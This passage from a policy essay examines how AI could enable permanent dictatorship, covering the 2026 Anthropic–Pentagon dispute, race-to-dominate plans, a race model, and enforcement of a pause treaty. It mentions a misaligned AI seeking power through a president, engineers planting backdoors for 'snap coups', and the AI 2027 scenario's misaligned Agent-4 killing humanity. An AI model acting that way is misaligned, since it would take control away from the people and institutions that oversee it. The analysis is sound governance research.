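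Carvalho also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how much revenue the state would have. In one of Carvalho's examples, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the state has very little to tax. A leader might then be too poor to dominate anyone unless he seized the robots. Kulveit and colleagues instead imagine a state with plenty of revenue from AI companies, which would put a would-be dictator in a much stronger position.

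These theories explain why a leader might stop needing the public, but not how he would get rid of a court that ruled against him.

### Why a head of government has the easiest route

Unlike a company boss, a president already has an army, and people are used to obeying him. Anyone else who wanted power, such as a company, a foreign state or a misaligned AI, might therefore do best by working through him.

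Hitler became chancellor legally, and Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan first won elections. Each then weakened the institutions that could have stopped him. A leader like this needs only a few people to help him break the law, as long as most others do nothing. They are likely to do nothing if every step might turn out to be legal and they could lose their jobs for resisting it.

AI could weaken each check in a different way:

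- **Civil servants** can delay an order, leak it or resign. If AI systems did their work, the leader would no longer need to persuade them.
- **Legislatures** control spending and question officials. A government run by AI would have fewer officials to question and fewer salaries to withhold, though it would still need money for chips and electricity.
- **Courts** have no army and rely on officials to obey their rulings. They are also slow, and machines might carry out an order completely before a judge had read the complaint.
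- **Voters** need to hear from an opposition and organise behind it. Surveillance could expose its plans, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the work.

Even after escaping these checks, a ruler becomes permanent only if he loses or cancels an election and stays in office anyway. Today, whether he succeeded would depend on whether soldiers and police obeyed him. With an automated army, it would depend on how the machines had been programmed to treat orders from a president whose term was over.

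### An alliance with an AI company

A head of government probably can't build the best AI alone, and a company that can build it has no soldiers, so each has a reason to work with the other.

The American government and AI companies might form an alliance without planning to take over anything. Carvalho describes how competition with China and a desperate need for growth could push the government to exempt the companies from rules on land, energy and data. It would then help fund their work, protect their secrets and choose which of them to favour. As workers lost their jobs and stopped paying income tax, the government would also depend on the companies for revenue, and they would gain a say in how it spent the money. Carvalho calls the result the "AI complex" and saw an early sign of it in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House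 in January 2025.

Cheap AI would make such an alliance less dangerous, because opponents could have good systems of their own. Carvalho thought this became more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model the same month. But a government could still protect its favourites by banning their competitors on security grounds.

The alliance might not last. Once the leader had AI that obeyed only him, he would no longer need the company's managers. They would know this, and might secretly make the AI loyal to themselves first.

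### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The refusal is some evidence of how much a supplier can restrain a leader.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

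On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Dario Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

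Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since it did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws, so a use could be legal but dangerous.

The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said Claude was a "black box" that Anthropic might alter or disable during a war. Officials pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports said was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

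The Pentagon's argument about vetoes is serious, because a company that could overrule an elected government would itself have a dangerous amount of power. But Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" implies. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. The two bans existed only in a contract. If officials had secretly broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower.

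### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The court noted that a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk. The order blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

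The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on September 25 in a case about a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a company that openly enforced its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

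The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

So a supplier can refuse a government and survive, at least if it has other customers and can go to court. The government even kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. But the Pentagon could still get capable AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the ban, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If three companies could supply the AI and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse is only one in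 eight. Punishing the first company to refuse also makes the others less likely to do so. A law against the two uses would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier, though a leader who controlled the legislature could have it repealed.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. These companies still need their engineers, which makes it safer for them to object. The engineers would have less influence once AI did their jobs.

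The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage a safeguard against coups. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. If a supplier's motives don't matter, a future defence secretary could argue that training an AI to refuse some orders makes it a supply-chain risk. The judges did not rule on such a case, and a rehearing might remove the problem.

### Institutions have survived new technology before

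Radio, television, computers and nuclear weapons gave leaders new powers, but the older democracies mostly kept their elections. American presidents have been able to order a nuclear strike since 1945 and have still left office when their terms ended. Federalism also makes a takeover harder, because the states run American elections and have their own courts and police.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got past the troops and voted within hours to end martial law, and the constitutional court later removed Yoon from office.

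This is good evidence that democratic institutions are tougher than they look, but they were helped by the soldiers in Seoul, many of whom were reluctant to use force against the legislators. Presidents who controlled thousands of nuclear weapons still needed officers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, because the weapons could destroy a city but not police it. AI would be the first technology to replace those people.

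The record is also worse outside the older democracies. A 2021 study that von Knebel cites found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a slide towards autocracy had begun. Economic development made a slide less likely to start but did not help stop one.

AI could also strengthen the checks. Judges could use it to decide urgent cases in days, and state governments and journalists could use it to find out what a president was doing. Von Knebel considers whether cheap autonomous weapons might make governments afraid of their citizens again, though terrorists would get these weapons too.

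The objection is therefore strong as long as governments depend on people, but how long that will be is uncertain. Americans would have at least two presidential elections to change course if automating the army and the civil service took ten years, but they might have none if it took eighteen months.

### Emergency powers in a race or a pause

In a race, a leader can say every delay helps the enemy. He can ask for secrecy, a single chain of command over AI, and exemptions from ordinary law, and he may sincerely believe he needs them. Courts tend to defer in such conditions. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

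The court then took until late September to decide the case, nearly seven months after the dispute became public. That is fast for a court, but if AI were greatly speeding up research, a leader who lost might already have machines that made the ruling irrelevant.

A pause run by the government could also put too much power in one office. To enforce it, officials would have to inspect data centres, control the sale of chips and punish companies that violated it. Even an honest leader would need these powers, but a dishonest one could use them to shut down AI that his opponents relied on, exempt his own security agencies from the pause, and accuse anyone who objected of endangering the public.

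A legislature could limit this danger by giving the powers to an independent regulator, making them expire unless legislators voted to renew them, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. These protections would work better during a pause than during a race, because the leader would still need people to enforce his orders. He might not need them if his own agencies kept developing AI in secret.

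## A democratic coalition races to win and dominate

Many people who fear permanent dictatorship want democracies to win the AI race and use their lead to stop any dictator from catching up. The two best-known versions of this plan date from 2024. Both assume that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which critics think would be dangerous no matter who held it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

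Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until April 2024, when the company fired him after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Later that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays whose main political argument is in *The free world must prevail*.

Like 80,000 Hours, Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991, and an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them, for example with millions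 of mouse-sized drones.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with this power could rule forever. He says he doesn't know what the right values are and does not claim that democracies simply have better ones, so he wants a system that can notice and correct its mistakes. That uncertainty is a good reason to fear any permanent winner, including a democratic one that stopped correcting itself.

A long lead would also make the work safer. America would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development with a two-month lead, but with a two-year lead it could stop for six months to check that its AI was under control. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a treaty fanciful, because a country that cheated could win within months. He thinks nuclear arms control was more stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have won by secretly building more.

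Under Aschenbrenner's plan, once America had clearly won, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on AI, and America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. This might prevent China from conquering the world, but it would leave the Chinese Communist Party free to entrench itself at home, perhaps with American technology. The deal would help the party survive, even though Aschenbrenner said in an interview that the stakes included "whether the CCP survives" (quoted in Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

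Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which manages more than $1.5 billion and gives him a financial interest in the industry.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope for an "eternal 1991", meaning that democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. This would be a kind of lock-in, and it would be good only as long as the dominant countries remained democracies.

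In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei worries that democracies armed with AI could turn it on their own people. He compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

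In June Amodei described the coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and chip-making machines, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another with AI, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. At home, he would ban autonomous weapons from law enforcement and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as good as the AI the government was using against them.

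These limits are sensible, but the coalition would have no good way to enforce them on its strongest member. If an American president ignored them, the allies could threaten to withhold the technology behind advanced chips, much of which is made by companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. That threat would be serious before a victory, but it might no longer work afterwards, once American AI could design substitutes.

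American policy also differs from what Amodei wants. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims in part to promote exports of American AI, as Anthropic notes with approval. But Amodei complains that people who talk about spreading American technology around the world treat AI as a trade issue, when he thinks it will matter at least as much as nuclear weapons.

### An unchecked winner

Amadori and colleagues call the belief behind both plans the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI can do AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing, and that the leader will then use AI to develop overwhelming weapons and use or threaten to use them to shut down every other country's AI programme. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains why a small lead might be enough. Chips and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude, so automated research could go very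 far before slowing down. The lead might not grow, though, if rivals could steal or copy each advance.

If the doctrine is right, a democratic victory is also dangerous, because a lead that could let China's leaders rule the world could let an American president do the same. A lead too small for a democratic government to abuse would probably also be too small for China to conquer the world with, which would make winning much less urgent.

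Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" inside the winning country, in which whoever controls a superintelligence suddenly overturns every other authority. An engineer or a foreign hacker could prepare one by planting a backdoor in the system. If the country had just gained dominance over all the others, the plotters would take over the world as well, and no foreign government could help remove them by sheltering the opposition or putting pressure on the new ruler, as other countries can after an ordinary coup.

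The need for soldiers and taxes once pushed rulers to share power. Even without a coup, a government with no dangerous rivals would need less of both.

The best historical evidence for trusting a democratic winner is that America was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world with them. But it had few bombs at first, and bombs can't govern a conquered country as a superintelligence might. Nor did everyone favor restraint. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

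### Rivals may not let anyone win

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Russell's proposal as one precedent in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They doubt that other powers would wait while one country built a superintelligence. Its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, because everyone might die if the country lost control of its AI, and everyone else might be at its mercy if it kept control.

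Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would probably begin by spying and then turn to secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that cool a data centre, fire missiles at the building, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

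They think the threat of sabotage already exists and could lead to a stalemate that delays superintelligence. Such a stalemate would make a world dictatorship less likely but would do much less to prevent a permanent dictatorship inside one of the great powers.

Sabotage deters a rival only if the saboteur can spot a dangerous project in time. If a few months' lead could be decisive, a government might have to attack based on a guess, and its attack could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger through inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and data centres far from cities. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. The last few months before a coalition won could be the most dangerous, because they would be its rivals' last chance to stop it.

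### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition makes teams careless. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

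A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or the other is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also pays a price, because it would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. That costs *ε*/2. Both teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

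*s* = *μ*/2*e*, and the chance of disaster = 1 − *μ*/2*e*.

If *μ* is at least 2*e*, skill matters so much more than corner-cutting that both teams choose complete safety. The table shows what happens when *μ* is 1:

| Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster | Expected value to each team | Expected value if both were completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
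| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The more a team fears its rival's rule, the more safety it will give up for a slightly better chance of winning. But the rival does the same, so each team still wins the race only half the time. When enmity is 1, racing cuts each team's chance of taking power from 50% to 25%, leaving a 50% chance of disaster. Both teams would be better off if both were completely safe, but either could then gain by giving up a little safety.

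The paper doesn't consider enmity above 1, which would describe someone who thought a rival's permanent dictatorship was worse than extinction. With an enmity of 2, the same formula gives a 75% chance of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

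The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a long lead. If both teams know that one is ahead in capability by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The other team could win only by being less safe than the leader by Δ, which is worth the risk only if the leader's safety level is above Δ/*e*. With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. But halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. If a coalition widened its lead in a way that frightened its rival, the added enmity could therefore cancel much of the benefit.

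Armstrong and colleagues find that, averaged over all possible leads, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example with enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close take more risks. More teams usually increase the danger too. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the chance of disaster would be 80%. Merging teams would reduce this risk, but having a single project would make a coup easier.

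Among other simplifications, the model assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous each safety level is and can't pause, sabotage each other or sign a treaty. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that AI may have to be fairly safe to be useful. Including either factor would probably lower the risk in the model.

For permanent dictatorship, the model's most important omission is what the winners do with their power. In the model, a team's own victory is worth 1 even if its leaders then make themselves dictators. If both teams took this danger seriously and valued their own victory at only 0.7, while still valuing a rival's at 0.2, they would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.63. The chance of disaster would then fall from 38% to 30%. So a country that admitted its own leaders might become dictators would have less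 reason to race.

### Who holds power in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how an AI race might end. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI, but its best system, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a prediction, not a recommendation.

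In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI builds robots at enormous speed, much as American factories learned to build a bomber every hour during the Second World War, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025). Once the AI has enough robots, it kills humanity with a bioweapon, so neither America nor China wins.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American government pools the country's computing power and sends outside researchers into OpenBrain. They shut down Agent-4 and switch to systems whose reasoning people can read. They eventually build a superintelligence aligned to the project's oversight committee, a small group that no electorate chose for the job. America has won and humanity is safe from the AI, but the committee now controls the most powerful technology in the world. Elections would still matter only if the committee let them, and a member who gained sole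 control of the AI could become a permanent dictator.

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about a follow-up to the scenario, sum up the two endings as extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The slowdown also depends on OpenBrain being far enough ahead of its competitors. In AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only a month behind, so OpenBrain could hardly slow down for longer than that without losing its lead, unless the government stopped all three.

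Kokotajlo's team wrote the best-known story of a successful American victory, but does not want America to aim for it. The team has since proposed a different course in *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The plan would also spread power widely and keep the arrangement reversible. Larsen, a member of the team, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

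### A winner with elections and courts

Supporters of a democratic victory reply that somebody will lead in AI whatever anyone does, so it should be a country with elections and courts. Anthropic argues that governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. This is a strong point, because a would-be dictator in America would have to get past judges, journalists, state governments and voters, whereas China's ruling party has already disabled most such obstacles.

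But a country or coalition can lead in AI without winning permanently. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line that settles the contest for good. If so, democracies could try to stay strong enough to deter an attack without trying to dominate everyone else. Rivals might not believe them, since a lead built for defence would look much like one built for conquest, but inspections could help reassure them.

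*Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes *Situational Awareness* for the belief that the AI race must have a winner, which can feed the race just as fear of China can. The criticism draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's security.

In *The AGI entente delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the coalition's strategy is flawed whatever one's politics and would harm America's own security. He sees no convincing plan for controlling the AI the coalition would build. If he is right, the winner's elections and courts will make no difference, because the AI will be in charge.

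It is also doubtful how democratic the race is. Torres (2026) complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Unlike Chinese citizens, voters in democracies can still change this through their legislators, but they would have to act before the race was over.

Even if there must be one winner, racing might not reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship. Suppose, for illustration, that an authoritarian winner has an 80% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship and a democratic winner has a 20% chance. If racing raises the democracies' chance of winning from 60% to 75%, the overall risk falls from 44% to 35%. But racing also encourages secrecy, emergency powers and the merging of AI projects, which make a takeover at home easier. If these raised the risk inside a democratic winner from 20%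 to 35%, the overall risk would be 46%, slightly higher than the 44% without racing.

With these figures, racing helps only if the risk of dictatorship inside the democratic winner is below 32%. Limits such as Amodei's would have to be working before the victory, because a leader with unbeatable AI would have little reason to accept them afterwards.

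## A worldwide pause and the machinery that enforces it

If even a democratic winner might become a permanent dictatorship, one alternative is a worldwide pause, in which nobody builds the most powerful AI until it is safe. A pause would keep would-be dictators from getting the obedient machines that permanent rule seems to require. But somebody would have to enforce it, and might become a dictator by doing so.

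### Fear as a reason for world government

In his chapter on totalitarianism, Bryan Caplan warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could persuade countries to unite under one government, which could then turn totalitarian. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He quoted the estimate in a 2008 post on Econlib, along with the doomsday scenario, which he found particularly scary.

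Caplan cites the results of drastic government action in the twentieth century. Countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while many that waged "total war" on it stifled growth and starved their people. He concluded that moderation and inaction are underrated.

That conclusion depends on the worries being overblown. In 2008 Caplan thought nuclear war was the only catastrophe in the book worth fearing, and he doubted that AI threatened his life more than flying did. If AI is much more dangerous than that, doing nothing is much less attractive, but a world government formed for a good reason could still be captured.

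One reader replied that people worried about asteroids were asking only for some telescopes, computers and cameras. How much power governments gain from a fear depends on what they need to do about it.

In his 2019 "vulnerable world" argument, Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, a few people among billions would do it, and the police would have to stop every one of them beforehand. Bostrom argues that a civilisation could survive such a discovery only with far better preventive policing and global cooperation.

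To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an official to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this now, and recognises that a tyrant could take it over.

The amount of surveillance required to enforce a pause depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs. Governments can watch data centres if it needs an enormous one, but they would have to watch everyone if a home computer is enough.

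### A company, a government or the whole world

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. One is that governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and the future becomes more totalitarian. How likely this is depends on who pauses.

The leading developer could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. For the same reasons, it adds little to the risk of totalitarian control. But leads are now only a few months long, so the pause would be short. It would also do little to prevent a coup by the company's own managers.

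A moratorium imposed by one government could last much longer. Bostrom thinks it would increase the risks of militarisation and of a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes powers he has no right to. The main problem is that the moratorium would probably exempt national security, which would shift the work to military projects with less transparency and democratic oversight.

An international ban could avoid this if it covered military projects too and inspectors could check them. Bostrom worries that such a ban might lead the world to give up advanced AI permanently, since nobody anywhere could continue the work, and that the enforcement regime might eventually lead to "some sort of global totalitarian system". Looser enforcement would reduce that danger, but development would continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states.

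Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his comparison doesn't establish which pause is safest. It does show that strict enforcement makes it harder for a national leader to build a loyal AI in secret but also makes the enforcer more powerful. Bostrom suggests that America and China might instead suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. That would take much less enforcement machinery than a ban lasting decades.

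### What one draft treaty would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, and has drafted an international ban that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the ban's full text, with explanations and historical precedents for its articles.

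The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from special exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

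The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, one of its 2025 models, with about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low as a precaution, because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it.

To enforce the limits, governments would keep track of chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its larger clusters. Inspectors would then use cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic to check what the chips were doing. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't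 verify.

The treaty would also require new chips to be tracked from the factory to the data centre, and would forbid research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to train general-purpose AI. People could keep using existing AI models.

### Who would be in charge

America and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the treaty. They would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the technical body that runs inspections. That body's director could change some limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote unless the council admitted them.

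Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence, treaty members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The treaty forbids members from using such an attack to annex territory or change a government. The council would review each attack afterwards, although its members are the two countries most able to carry one out.

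The vetoes protect well against a single world dictator. An American president could not use the council to gain an advantage over China without Chinese consent, and a Chinese leader would likewise need American consent. But the vetoes do not protect anyone from the two governments acting together. If both leaders wanted to rule forever, they could amend the treaty to allow each of them an AI police force. This would resemble the pact that two dictators could make using the unbreakable treaties MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss.

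The vetoes also weaken inspections. The council must agree unanimously to a surprise inspection, so America or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would have to rely on its spies or threaten to leave, which requires a year's notice according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter to national security. Inspectors might therefore have the least access to secret military projects, which are among the most likely sources of a permanent dictatorship.

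The chips could also contain a mechanism that lets the council disable them remotely. This could stop a government from seizing a data centre and using it for banned training. But a single ruler who gained control of the mechanism could switch off AI systems that his opponents depended on.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is far worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. A pause would leave time to set up institutions to govern superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency in the meantime.

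The reply is persuasive about the next few years. With no new superintelligence, a ruler who captured the treaty's machinery would still need people to run his army and police, unless existing AI could replace them. The reply is less persuasive about a pause lasting decades, because honest people would have to control the machinery the whole time.

### From watching chips to watching people

Most people would hardly notice the limits on chips. Large data centres could stay privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

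The limits on research would be much more intrusive. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, and the treaty's technical body could monitor the jobs of people who had worked on banned subjects and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Close monitoring might therefore affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, though the ban on publishing would apply to everyone.

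The research limits exist because AI would still improve through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing power an AI needs by two-thirds each year, the chip limit would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection.

The limit would drop from 16 H100s to one in about 2.5 years. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so the limit would reach them after roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes or accept that the pause was failing. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

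The research ban is meant to control a fairly small group of experts so that governments never have to watch everyone. It might work for some years, since most researchers obey the law and want a normal career. But a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach to AI without attracting much attention, and a government that feared extinction would be tempted to search very hard for them.

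The rules on using AI may also need to be stricter than the draft suggests. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would need more invasive controls on how people used it. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would probably have to include checks on what people ask AI to do, at least in large data centres. AI companies already monitor some use, for example to catch people trying to make biological weapons, and a government with the same access could also search for dissidents.

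*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train AI and to run it. Laws and security features built into AI chips would enforce the caps. Governments could check compliance through the few companies that make the hardware, so they would rely less on questioning researchers. A cap on running AI could also limit how many AI police a ruler could use, which the MIRI draft does not do. But built-in caps would not stop people from finding algorithms that do more with the permitted computing power, and whoever could change the caps would have a lot of power.

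### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that reveal tampering. It has existed since 1957 without becoming anything like a world government, which is evidence that countries can accept intrusive inspections of a dangerous technology and keep their independence.

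AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that would help enforce a pause. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with at least 10,000 H100 chips, though clusters of fewer than 100 might be very hard to find.

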